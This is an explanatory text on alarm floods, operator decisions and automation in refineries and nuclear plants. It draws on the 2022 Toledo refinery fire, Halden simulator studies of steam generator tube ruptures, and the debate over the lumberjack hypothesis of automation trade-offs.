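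There may still have been time to help the Morrissey brothers, who opened the first valve to the ground about five minutes after the shutdown order. By then they needed to know that the drum held naphtha, and comparing two gauges in the drum could have shown this. One measured the liquid's height by radar, whatever the liquid was. The other calculated the height from the liquid's weight, assuming it was about as dense as water. Naphtha is only 72% as dense as water, so when the radar gauge read full, the other read about 67%. The owner has since added an alarm that sounds when the readings differ by more than 10 percentage points, a gap that strongly suggests the drum contains hydrocarbons. Like comparing temperature with boiling point at Three Mile Island, comparing the gauges needs no machine learning.

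The alarm flood also affected the outcome less than the alarm totals suggest. The CSB judged that operators with fewer alarms might have traced the overflow and stopped it, and it blamed the flood for their slow response to the drum's alarm. But when the operators eventually saw that alarm, they had the drum drained. The enclosed drain to the flare could remove about 9,800 barrels a day, while more than 18,700 were flowing towards the drum, so draining it sooner would only have delayed the overflow. To prevent it, the operators needed to connect the alarm with a valve they had opened in another unit half an hour earlier.

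### How one fault becomes thousands of alarms

Engineers usually set alarms one instrument at a time. Each vessel might have a high-level alarm and a high-high alarm above it, with others for pressure, temperature and flow. Each alarm makes sense alone, but when one vessel overfills, the next receives too much liquid, a pump or compressor stops, and units further along lose their feed. Each of these events sets off its own alarms, all on the same screen.

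A reading that hovers near its limit can make an alarm flood worse by triggering the same alarm dozens of times. Other alarms stay on for hours and stop being informative. Equipment that operators have deliberately shut down may also set off alarms for low flow or low pressure, which are normal when it is idle.

The two main guides to acceptable alarm rates are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a US standard. EEMUA treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in steady operation, and ISA puts the manageable maximum at about two every ten minutes. Operators can usually cope with up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset, and a higher rate is commonly called a flood. EEMUA considers more than 100 alarms in those ten minutes clearly excessive.

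| | Alarms in ten minutes | Seconds per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation, EEMUA 191 | 1 | 600 |
| Manageable maximum on average, ISA-18.2 | 2 | 300 |
| Threshold of a flood | 10 | 60 |
| Toledo, quietest period of the night shift before the fire | 24 | 25 |
| Toledo, average from 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. | 52 | 12 |
| Toledo, busiest period of the night shift before the fire | 281 | 2 |

The Toledo console recorded 3,712 alarms in those twelve hours. At one minute each, they would have taken one operator about 62 hours. Two operators shared the work on the night shift, but even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about four seconds per alarm in the busiest period. That is enough time to silence an alarm, but not to compare it with other readings and decide what caused it.

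A long-term average can hide a day like this. Suppose a console had 3,712 alarms in one twelve-hour period and only one every ten minutes for the rest of a 30-day month. Its monthly average would be 1.8 alarms per ten minutes, within ISA's limit. The CSB therefore recommended that the refinery stop relying on a single monthly average, and asked ISA to set targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate. The CSB reports that the refinery now reviews floods daily and monthly, and follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

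### Why operators keep a troubled unit running

Fewer alarms would have made the operators' work easier, but the most important decision in both accidents was whether to keep the unit running, and there were reasonable arguments for doing so.

Cost is the obvious reason to avoid a full shutdown. The Toledo refinery could process about 160,000 barrels a day, so at an illustrative profit of $10 a barrel, each day of complete shutdown would cost $1.6 million. The accident cost as much as a year of complete shutdown, but managers deciding at 3 p.m. weigh a certain loss from shutting down against an unlikely one from continuing. Hot circulation also gave them a cheaper option than a full shutdown.

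Stopping and restarting a process carry their own dangers. Temperatures and flows move outside their usual ranges, crews work through many manual steps, and some gauges and alarms are unreliable until the process settles. In 2005, an explosion during a start-up at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people after operators overfilled a tower. Shutting down only part of a refinery can also disrupt the units still running. At Toledo, stopping the hydrotreater left the naphtha without its usual destination and upset the crude tower for the rest of the day. Stopping one unit safely may therefore mean slowing or stopping those that feed it.

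It is harder to judge how much hope of recovery influenced the decision to continue. By 4:30 p.m. the tower was beginning to settle, which seemed to justify continuing, although its pressure was still much closer to the relief valves' limits than it had been that morning. One operator told CSB investigators that he saw the evening's events as a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this". Operators do recover from most upsets, so they learn to expect success. Each small correction also renews their hope, and there is no single point at which they clearly should give up.

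Refinery staff had "stop work authority", the right to halt anything they considered unsafe. The CSB considers this a last resort because it requires one person, often under stress, to disagree with a group. Several radio calls that morning expressed such concerns, but the coordinator still took seven minutes to approve the bypass.

### Should the decision be automatic?

The strongest case for automation at Toledo is a trip, or interlock, that could have closed the naphtha feed valve when the gas plant's column became too full. The design team had considered one, but a 2016 review may have deleted it because the team thought a relief valve was enough. The relief valve protected the column from bursting but could not stop liquid from leaving through the gas bypass.

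In November 2019, operators opened the same feed valve during another upset, and naphtha again reached the fuel gas drum. They closed the valve before the liquid got to the furnaces. The refinery investigated but added no automatic protection, so in 2022 it still depended on someone noticing and understanding the problem in time.

A trip also has drawbacks. A bad sensor may trigger it, and even a justified trip can shift the problem elsewhere. At Toledo, closing the feed would have left the overhead drum overfull and might have tripped the compressor that the operators were trying to protect. The lost production would have been expensive, but a far smaller loss than the fire.

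The number of false trips a refinery can tolerate depends on how much equipment each one shuts down. As a rough calculation, suppose a trip would prevent one accident as costly as Toledo's every 100 years, saving about $6 million a year on average, without counting lives. If needlessly closing the feed valve costs $100,000, about 60 false trips a year would cancel the saving. If each false trip stops the entire crude unit and costs $5 million, slightly more than one a year would cancel it. (The costs per trip and the accident rate are illustrative.) Each unnecessary restart also adds danger, and crews who see many false trips may disable the trip.

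Engineers can reduce false trips by using three sensors and requiring two to agree. If each sensor wrongly reads high 1% of the time and they fail independently, two or more will wrongly read high at once about 0.03% of the time. A shared fault, such as the wrong assumption about density, removes much of that benefit.

Bainbridge's rule that simple, cheap shutdowns should be automatic fits the feed valve well. Stopping the crude tower is harder to decide because it depends on what neighbouring units can absorb. Fixed conditions agreed in advance are still better than relying on a tired crew's judgement, as the owner recognised by setting new pressure limits. Software could track those conditions and start hot circulation by default unless a named supervisor gives a reason to continue. A person would still make the final decision but would no longer have to be the first to propose stopping.

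There is less reason to give that decision to a model trained on the plant's history. Its training data would include thousands of upsets that ended well and very few disasters, so its predictions could easily be as optimistic as the operators'. The model would be more useful for alerting operators that the tower had exceeded its pressure limit for the eighth time, or that a proposed change of feed would send more naphtha to a drum with no spare outlet.

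### What software can do with a flood

There are four main ways to make a flood more manageable, and the Toledo accident shows the strengths and weaknesses of each.

**Suppression by plant state** hides alarms that are irrelevant in the current conditions, such as low flow through a stopped pump. Engineers can write the rules by hand, or a program can learn to recognise the state from the readings. If the state is misidentified, suppression can hide alarms that matter. Operators considered Toledo's gas plant bypassed, but its gas inlet and bypass were both open. A rule that silenced the whole plant as out of service could have hidden the rising level in its column.

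**Grouping by cause** gathers related alarms under their likely source. The software may use a map of pipes and controls, or search past data for alarms that regularly precede others. At Toledo it would also have needed the record of operators' actions, because the link between the full column and the full fuel gas drum was a valve that operators opened. The map would also have needed to include the route through the gas bypass. The safety reviews before the gas plant opened had missed that route, so a map based on them would have lacked it.

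**Matching against past floods** compares the order of the latest alarms with earlier episodes, allowing for extra, missing or rearranged alarms. A good match could show operators what went wrong before and how the crew responded. The 2019 overflow was an excellent precedent for the 2022 one because closing the feed valve had worked. But the 2019 overflow began with a loss of steam pressure and the 2022 overflow with a change of crude, so the alarm sequences might have looked alike only near the end. Serious accidents are rare, so a program may have one useful example or none.

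**Ranking by time left** puts the most urgent problem first. For a filling vessel, the estimate is

time left = (level limit − current level) ÷ rate of rise.

This would probably have moved the fuel gas drum to the top of the list. Naphtha reached a furnace about ten minutes after the drum's first alarm, and the operators took more than half of that time to radio the crew. But the estimate depends on an accurate gauge. The weight-based gauge stopped rising at about 67%, so a program using it would have rated the drum as not urgent. When the crew opened a valve beside that gauge, the reading fell to zero, as if the drum had emptied.

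Ranking is safer than suppression because it leaves every alarm available, though an alarm at position 200 on a list is hidden in practice. Grouping also hides alarms if operators see only the supposed cause. An AI adviser that recommends an action, like the one researchers tried in a simulated formaldehyde plant, adds the risk of a wrong recommendation.

Fewer alarms alone are therefore poor evidence that the software works. If software had hidden 95% of Toledo's alarms, the day's average would have fallen to fewer than three every ten minutes, although the busiest period would still have had 14. But if one in 1,000 of the roughly 3,500 hidden alarms had been essential, operators would have missed three or four essential alarms. A convincing trial would replay recorded floods in their original order, withhold later data from the software, and measure how soon the operator sees the alarm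 that matters and how often the software hides it. It should include faults absent from the training data.

At 6:39 p.m., seven minutes before the Toledo fire, a detector near the fuel gas drum found enough flammable vapour to burn. Its horn sounded outdoors, but a configuration error in the alarm management software had disabled the alarm in the control room. The console still showed the reading, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone inside knew the men were releasing liquid onto the ground. Gas detector alarms and others that warn of immediate danger to people belong on a short list that no program can suppress, and staff should regularly check that each one still reaches the operator.

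## How long crews take to handle a steam generator tube rupture

The Toledo operators had most of a day in which a shutdown would have worked, but when a tube breaks in a nuclear plant's steam generator, instructors expect the crew to find the damaged generator and close it off within about 20 minutes. Researchers have timed 14 crews at this task, and the times show what people do well unaided, where an aid could save minutes, and which decisions are needed too soon to leave to people.

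### What a broken tube does

Reactor coolant flows through thousands of narrow tubes inside a steam generator, at more than twice the pressure of the water boiling around them. If a tube breaks, coolant pours into the steam side. NRC's *Issue 163* explains that the tubes are part of the barrier that contains radioactive material, so a leak can carry some of it outdoors through the steam system. The leak also drains water that the plant may need for long-term cooling.

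Closing the valves around the damaged generator limits the release, but the leak continues until the pressure in the reactor circuit falls to the pressure in the generator. The crew must cool the reactor coolant before lowering its pressure, because hot coolant would boil, as it did at Three Mile Island. They cool it by releasing steam from the undamaged generators, then reduce the pressure, and finally stop the injection pumps, which would otherwise raise the pressure again.

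If the crew is slow, the damaged generator fills with water. A relief valve may then open and release more radioactive material, or the steam line may break. According to NRC (2013), a tube rupture at the Ginna plant in 1982 filled the steam side of a generator with water, which entered the steam lines and escaped.

| Task | Automatic equipment | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the reactor | Inserts the control rods if coolant pressure falls too far | Usually shuts it down first |
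| Keep the core covered | Starts safety injection and backup feedwater | Checks that both are working |
| Find the damaged generator | Sounds radiation alarms and displays water levels | Decides which generator is leaking |
| Isolate it | Takes no action in an ordinary rupture | Closes its steam outlets, stops its feedwater, and sends a colleague to check valves outside the control room |
| Cool the coolant | Closes the steam lines if the crew releases steam too fast | Releases steam from the undamaged generators |
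| Lower the pressure | Takes no action | Opens a spray or relief valve and closes it at the right moment |
| Stop injection | Takes no action | Stops all but one pump and shuts the injection valves |

Automatic equipment protects the core in the first minutes. The crew diagnoses the rupture and takes most of the actions that limit the release.

### Fourteen crews, two versions of the accident

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, collected the crew times in autumn 2006. Its partners wanted to test human reliability analysis (HRA) methods, which estimate how often operators will fail at a task. The first two volumes of *International HRA Empirical Study*, by Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) and Bye, Lois and colleagues (2011), describe how the crews handled the tube rupture.

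All 14 crews came from the same plant. Each had a shift supervisor, a reactor operator who read out the procedure, and an assistant who carried out most of the actions. After about eight hours of preparation, they worked on a full-scope simulator with screens instead of the panels they used at their plant. Every crew faced both a simple and a masked version of the rupture.

In the simple version, the leak set off radiation alarms almost immediately. In the masked version, a steam line broke at nearly the same time as the tube. The reactor shut down and the steam line valves closed automatically, as they should after such a break. The researchers also disabled the remaining radiation readings on the steam side. The clearest remaining sign of the broken tube was the water level, which rose in one generator but not in the other two.

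| Isolating the damaged generator | Simple version | Masked version |
|---|---|---|
| Time criterion | 20 min | 25 min |
| Fastest crew | 10 min 23 s | 19 min 59 s |
| Median | about 15 min | about 26 min |
| Slowest crew | 21 min 52 s | 45 min 27 s |
| Crews that failed | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Every crew eventually isolated the right generator. Two crews took longer than 20 minutes in the simple version, but the researchers excused one because it had correctly started with a procedure for small leaks. The criteria reflect how quickly instructors expect a trained crew to work, and missing one does not mean the core would have been damaged.

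Diagnosis accounted for nearly all of the extra time. Crews took an average of seven minutes to move from the general emergency procedure to the tube rupture procedure in the simple version, and almost 21 minutes in the masked version. Isolation took about five minutes in one version and six in the other.

At step 19 of the general procedure, crews checked for radiation on the steam side. In the simple version, all 14 crews found it and switched to the tube rupture procedure. In the masked version, the readings were normal. Lois and colleagues found that most crews, and possibly all, did not consider that the steam line monitors could not detect radiation with the steam line valves closed. Two steps later, crews had to judge whether the coolant pressure was stable. Several saw that it was falling but attributed the drop to cooling, and six crews turned to the procedure for stopping injection.

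Most crews recovered by reasoning from the rising water level. Only five had a written step that guided or confirmed their decision to switch. In one crew, the reactor operator suggested a tube rupture while the supervisor favoured stopping injection, and the supervisor agreed after several minutes of discussion. Six crews had not begun to cool the coolant by the time the damaged generator was full.

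The symptom-based procedure therefore worked quickly when the expected symptom appeared, but left the diagnosis to the crew when it did not.

### Errors after the diagnosis

The later tasks were easier to diagnose, but some were harder to carry out. To lower the coolant temperature, crews followed an instruction to release steam at the maximum rate. Four crews in the simple version did this while the pressure difference was large, which triggered an automatic system that closed the steam lines. Three of them did not immediately realise what had happened, and one exceeded the 15-minute criterion by ten seconds. Cooling was faster on average in the masked version, partly because the steam lines were already closed and the crews had only one method.

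Lowering the coolant pressure briefly required close attention, because the pressure fell quickly once the relief valve was open and the crew had to watch three separate conditions for closing it. Crews were supposed to bring the coolant below the pressure in the damaged generator, but five in the simple version and seven in the masked version stopped too soon. Most missed by only a few atmospheres, which the researchers did not count as failure. One crew in the simple version stopped about 15 atmospheres too high without anyone noticing.

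The researchers then tested a fault much like the one at Three Mile Island. When crews in the masked version closed the relief valve, it kept leaking at about 6% of full flow. Seven crews saw an indicator that correctly showed the relief valve as open, and all seven ordered the block valve closed within three minutes. The other seven saw an indicator that wrongly showed the relief valve as closed, and none acted within the five-minute criterion. The fastest took 5 minutes 53 seconds, three took between 18 and 34 minutes, and three never closed the block valve.

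The leak was small enough for the injection pumps to compensate, so for most of these crews the coolant pressure was steady or rising during the five minutes. Bye and colleagues concluded that the crews had no obvious reason to investigate the valve. The evidence of the leak was in the tank that received the discharge, and the crews would have had to check that tank on their own initiative. A simple program could check the tank's temperature and level every time someone closed the valve.

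The study's results may not fully apply to other plants. The crews practised a tube rupture twice a year, which probably made them faster in the simple version. They also held short meetings during emergencies, which is not standard practice in the United States. No crew had an AI adviser, so the results show where one might save time but not how much.

### Time available and time required

An analyst could compare the average isolation time in the simple version, 16 minutes 10 seconds, with the 20 minutes allowed and conclude that crews have enough time. Yet two of the 14 took longer. PNNL (2024), the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that single figures of this kind can hide the variation among crews and plant conditions. The probability of being too slow is

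*P*(too slow) = *P*(time required > time available).

A larger break fills the steam generator sooner, leaving crews less time to respond, and a masked break takes longer to diagnose. Small samples make the crews' failure rate hard to measure. One failure in 14 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 34%.

A crew can also fail with plenty of time left by doing the wrong thing. PNNL describes an NRC method that adds the two probabilities:

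*P*(failure) ≈ *P*(too slow) + *P*(wrong action).

Adding the probability that a crew is too slow to the probability that it acts wrongly counts an event twice if the crew does both, but the error is small when both probabilities are small. In a later version of the method, the NRC adjusts the chance of a wrong action for conditions such as staffing, training, distraction, fatigue and the reliability of the information. The sum is useful for judging software aids because an aid that makes a crew faster may also make it more likely to act wrongly.

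### Why designers do not count on the first minutes

Before there is a crew to measure, designers have to decide which actions it could take in time. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANS-58.8, 1984) set rules for the minimum time designers must allow in a safety analysis before they can count on an operator's action. If the action is needed sooner, they must automate it or redesign the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, explains that the rules included conservative margins because designers applied them early, when they had little detail about the plant.

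The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track the times they rely on, so a plant can test those times against its own crews' performance.

*Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), advises that safety systems should keep a plant within its limits for about 30 minutes without operator action. The 30 minutes start at the first indication that the plant needs protection.

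These rules govern what designers may assume, and crews may act sooner. In a tube rupture, automatic shutdown and injection can protect the core for half an hour, but a crew that waited that long to isolate the generator would release more radioactive material than necessary. The rules also do not guarantee that a crew will finish within that time. In the masked version at Halden, three of the 14 crews had not isolated the generator after 30 minutes.

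Only a few decisions in this accident therefore have to be automated because of time limits, chiefly shutting down the reactor and starting safety injection. Designers can choose whether people or machines make the other decisions, and a faster response is not always safer.

### When a faster crew fails more often

The following example uses invented figures. A crew takes a median of 12 minutes to isolate the generator. The time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. An AI aid cuts the median to 9 minutes but gives the wrong diagnosis in 5% of events. The crew follows wrong advice half the time, which counts as a failure. When the crew rejects wrong advice, it performs as if it had no aid.

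For a median *m* and time available *t*, the probability of being too slow is

*P*(too slow) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / 0.4),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. With 20 minutes available, the calculation has three steps.

1. Without the aid, ln(20/12) / 0.4 = 1.28, so the crew is too slow in 10.1% of events.
2. When the aid is right, ln(20/9) / 0.4 = 2.00, so the crew is too slow in 2.3% of events.
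3. The aid is right in 95% of events, wrong and followed in 2.5%, and wrong and rejected in 2.5%. The total failure rate is (0.95 × 2.3%) + 2.5% + (0.025 × 10.1%) = 4.9%.

The same steps with 30 minutes available give the second column below.

| | 20 minutes available | 30 minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure without the aid** | **10.1%** | **1.1%** |
| Aid right, crew too slow | 2.2% | 0.1% |
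| Aid wrong, crew follows it | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Aid wrong, crew rejects it but is too slow | 0.3% | less than 0.1% |
| **Failure with the aid** | **4.9%** | **2.7%** |

The aid halves the failure rate when crews have 20 minutes and more than doubles it when they have 30. The extra ten minutes remove almost all the failures caused by slowness, so the aid has little left to prevent, but it still misleads the crew in 2.5% of events. The failure rates with and without the aid are equal at about 25 minutes. With 20 minutes available, the aid could be wrong in almost 15% of events and still reduce failures overall, but with 30 minutes it would have to be wrong in fewer than 2%.

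The example may underestimate the aid. A crew with 30 minutes has more time to check the advice and might notice a mistake early enough to correct it. But the aid would help only if the share of wrong advice that ends in failure fell from 50% to below about 19%. The example also assumes that an unaided crew never isolates the wrong generator.

However, real crews vary less than in the example. The Halden times had a log standard deviation of only about 0.2 within each version. With that spread and the same medians, an unaided crew would fail in about 0.5% of events even with 20 minutes available, and the aid would raise this to 2.5%. Developers therefore need the whole distribution of crew times to predict whether an aid will help. When time is plentiful, the crew could make their own diagnosis first and use the aid to check it.

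### Four tests for delegating a decision

The example and the Halden results suggest four questions to ask before giving a decision to a machine.

- **Time available.** How many crews would finish too late without help?
- **Quality of the evidence.** If the main reading were false, would an independent measurement reveal it?
- **Reversibility.** Could the crew undo a wrong action before it did serious harm?
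- **Cost.** How does the cost of acting needlessly compare with the cost of waiting?

The cost test uses the same threshold as the decision about injection at Three Mile Island, *C* / (*C* + *L*), but here *C* is the cost of acting needlessly and *L* is the loss from failing to act.

Some parts of a decision may pass these tests while others fail, so it helps to divide the decision first. One way is to use the decision ladder, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1970s. One side of the ladder goes up from noticing a problem, through gathering observations, to identifying the state of the plant. At the top, the operator weighs competing goals. The other side goes down from choosing a target, through planning the steps, to carrying them out. Experts often skip from a familiar observation straight to a known procedure. A designer can draw the ladder for one decision and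 mark which steps the machine should do, which the crew should do, and where one must pass information to the other.

In the simple version at Halden, the radiation alarm let crews take such a shortcut. In the masked version, the alarm was missing, so they had to reason through the whole ladder. Crews needed the most help in the masked version, but a program that automated only the shortcut would have been least useful there.

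An automatic trip, which shuts down the reactor, passes all four tests. It may have to happen within seconds, and several independent instruments can show that it is necessary. A needless trip reduces output and causes some wear on equipment, but the plant can restart. Operators can currently also shut the reactor down early, as most Halden crews did in the simple version, but they cannot easily prevent an automatic trip. This arrangement uses their foresight while limiting the harm from a mistaken diagnosis.

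Most crews had enough time to isolate the damaged generator in the simple version, but only half did in the masked version. The evidence also varied, but a program could have improved it by comparing flows, as it could have done at Milford Haven. If nobody is feeding a generator and its level keeps rising, water is probably coming through a broken tube, whatever the radiation monitors show. The program would have to allow for the level changes that follow a shutdown or a broken steam line.

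The consequences of a mistake depend on which part of the isolation the machine performs. Closing off the wrong generator removes a working route for cooling and leaves the leak open. Stopping feedwater to a generator with a high and rising level is easier to reverse, provided enough water still covers the tubes. Twelve of the 14 crews in the simple version stopped feedwater before they reached the tube rupture procedure. A machine could reasonably do this automatically and leave the full isolation to the crew.

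The decision to start depressurisation is less suitable for automation than the decision to stop it. Opening the relief valve deliberately creates a second leak, and the valve may not close again. By this point the crew has already spent more than 20 minutes on the accident and can take a moment to confirm that the coolant is cool enough. Once the pressure is falling, an automatic controller can track all three stopping conditions at once and close the valve on time, which many crews failed to do. It could then check the discharge tank for signs of a leak and close the block valve if it found any. The crew could reopen the block valve if the controller was wrong.

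### Approval, veto or full automation

Designers can give the crew authority over a machine's proposal by requiring human approval, where the machine waits for permission, or by allowing a human veto, where it announces what it will do and proceeds after a set delay unless someone objects. The difference matters most when the crew is too busy to answer, because the machine then acts only under the veto design.

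Let *m* be the probability that nobody answers in time and *w* the probability that the proposal is wrong. Under approval, silence blocks correct actions, at an expected cost of *m*(1 − *w*)*L*. Under a veto, it lets wrong actions through, at an expected cost of *mwC*. A veto is therefore better when

(1 − *w*)*L* > *wC*.

The probability that the crew doesn't respond affects how much the choice between veto and approval matters, but not which is better. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, a veto is better unless a needless action does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. This favours a veto for closing a block valve, but may favour approval for opening a relief valve, especially as a crew that is slow to approve usually just delays the action.

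The calculation covers only the events in which nobody answers. When the crew answers, they may approve a bad proposal or veto a good one. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5 of every 100 events, and the crew catches half of its errors but also blocks 5% of its correct actions. Over 100 events, their vetoes would prevent 2.5 wrong actions and block about 4.8 correct ones. Keeping the veto would make sense only if a wrong action did about twice as much harm as a missed one. Three Mile Island shows how much harm blocking a correct action can do. Experiments on reliance have measured how often people accept wrong advice.

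Full automation is best when the crew has too little time to add useful judgement, or when their interventions do more harm than good. It is a poor choice when one false reading could cause the automation to act wrongly and the crew has other ways to find out what is happening.

The veto period also has to be long enough for the crew to judge the proposal. When the relief valve indicator at Halden correctly showed an open valve, five of the seven crews ordered the block valve closed within 30 seconds. One minute would probably be long enough to veto that decision. But crews took about seven minutes to move to the tube rupture procedure even in the simple version of the scenario, so a one-minute veto period for isolating a generator would in practice be full automation.

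## Simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews on more and less automation

Moving from approval to veto to full automation gives a machine progressively more of the work. According to a well-known hypothesis in human factors research, each step improves normal operation but makes failures worse. If this is true in nuclear control rooms, an AI that handles emergencies well for years could leave the crew less able to cope when the AI fails. Researchers at Halden, where the tube rupture study took place, tested the hypothesis with licensed crews. Their results did not fit the hypothesis, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew.

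### The lumberjack hypothesis

The lumberjack hypothesis is named for the idea that a taller tree falls harder. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, explains that automation helps while it is correct and hurts when it fails. The hypothesis makes four predictions about what happens as the degree of automation rises.

1. Performance improves while the automation works.
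2. Workload falls.
3. Situation awareness falls, because operators no longer have to gather and interpret the readings themselves.
4. Performance after the automation fails gets worse, because operators must take over without knowing the state of the plant.

Loss of awareness is the proposed cause of poor performance after a failure. A study in which awareness rises with automation therefore challenges that explanation as well as the prediction that automation reduces awareness.

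Even if all four predictions are correct, more automation may be the better choice. As with the choice between approval and veto, this depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm each failure does. If the automation fails once in 100 tasks, the extra harm from a failure must be more than 99 times the gain from a success for the extra automation to do more harm than good. A ratio that high would be unusual in an office but is plausible in a reactor, where a success may save a few minutes and a failure may damage the core.

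The main evidence for the hypothesis is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Participants did tasks such as finding faults in a simulated process, keeping a value on target or making decisions with a computer's advice. The researchers ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

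| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 |

The benefit for routine performance is well supported, but the evidence for harms is weaker. The fall in awareness was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The fall in workload was not significant. Harm seemed most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. An AI does this when it recommends how to respond to a fault as well as naming it.

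Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students: two used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the four, worsened in another and showed no significant trend in the other two. Only the air traffic experiment measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant trend. This is too little evidence to refute the hypothesis, but it shows that researchers had hardly tested it on professionals.

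### Eight crews and a valve that would not close

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) addressed that gap with data that Halden researchers had collected in 2002 for another purpose. Eight licensed crews of three carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system in a full-scope simulator. A valve failed to close in every scenario, but the scenarios differed in which valve failed and why.

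Each crew worked under four conditions. In one they followed the procedure manually, and in the other three a computerised procedure system called COPMA gave them increasing levels of support. The researchers recorded response times, and experts scored the crews' actions. The operators also rated their workload, their cooperation with the automation, and any difficulty staying "in the loop", meaning involved enough to follow and control what was happening.

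The researchers measured situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire. After each scenario, operators judged the importance of eight process measurements, such as a pressure or a level, and the researchers compared the operators' answers with those of experts.

| Measure | Predicted change with more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time and expert score after the valve failed | Worse | No significant effect |
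| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher, *F*(3, 63) = 2.68 |
| Rated difficulty staying in the loop | Greater | Greater, *F*(3, 63) = 5.12 |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | No direct prediction | Worse, *F*(3, 63) = 14.69 |

The *F* value compares the differences between conditions with the unexplained variation in the answers, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real difference. The value for awareness is at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the other two are well above it.

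The effect sizes need careful reading. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for awareness, which would mean that the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the relevant variation. That figure comes from a separate test for a steady rise across the four conditions. The overall *F* value gives a smaller effect:

partial eta-squared = 3*F* / (3*F* + 63) = 0.11.

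The same formula gives 0.20 for difficulty staying in the loop and 0.41 for cooperation, matching the published figures. When calculated the same way, the operators' complaints about higher automation were therefore stronger evidence than their gain in awareness.

### What survives the dispute

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues welcomed a study with professional crews but argued that it had not properly tested the lumberjack hypothesis.

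Their most important objection is that a valve in the plant stuck while COPMA continued to work. To test the hypothesis directly, the researchers would have had to switch COPMA off without warning or make it recommend a wrong step. One might reasonably expect a crew with more computer support to handle a stuck valve at least as well as before. The result is useful evidence about plant faults, but it provides little evidence about how crews perform when their computer support fails.

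The study also did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack hypothesis describes a trade-off between good routine performance and poor performance after a failure, so the study cannot show whether that trade-off exists.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the awareness questionnaire. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators may be able to answer correctly from general knowledge of the plant, and those who answer after the scenario have had time to work out what happened. In response to such doubts, Jamieson and Skraaning said that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. This suggests that it measures something real, but not necessarily whether operators knew the state of the plant when the valve stuck.

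With only eight crews, the experiment also has a serious problem with statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A standard comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired results. If response times varied as much as isolation times did in the tube rupture study, and crews' times in the two conditions were uncorrelated, automation would have to lengthen a typical response by about 40% for the experiment to detect the change reliably. A test for a trend across all four conditions would be somewhat more sensitive but could still easily miss a 15% slowdown.

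The crews probably also came to expect the fault, because each crew saw a valve stick in scenario after scenario. A real failure after years of reliable service would be a surprise. The crews also had no other tasks competing with the procedure for their attention, and such tasks are one of the main reasons people stop monitoring automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning gave the operators' ratings little weight because measured performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought this unjustified, since the questions about staying in the loop directly addressed the hypothesis. Experienced crews may have noticed a real difficulty and worked harder to overcome it. Or they may have disliked a system that took over part of their job. The ratings do not show which explanation is right, but they are a reason to investigate higher automation further.

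In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each criticism and maintained their sceptical conclusion. They saw no logical reason to treat null results as uninformative and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. They may be right, but an experiment that could miss a 15% slowdown cannot show that the effect is so small.

Designers still should not assume that the hypothesis predicts how licensed crews will behave, because the evidence for it comes mostly from students doing simple tasks. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that awareness always falls when automation increases, but it does not show that crews can safely take over from a highly automated system that has failed.

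### The difficulty of ranking automation in a real plant

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed three other experiments. One took place in 2002 on a simulator belonging to EDF, the French electricity company. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the experiment found no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. Judging by the published statistics, there were probably only about six of them, so the experiment is weak evidence that automation does no harm after a failure.

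A 2009 experiment at Halden used automation that took a plant from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when something failed. The researchers expected operators to lose track of the plant, or fall "out of the loop", and looked for signs of this in awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to fall out of the loop. The screening identified 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the crew stayed in the loop. Closer analysis of the 17 did not reveal the expected drop in performance. This exploratory experiment shows that crews can stay involved under high automation, but not whether they would have done better under less.

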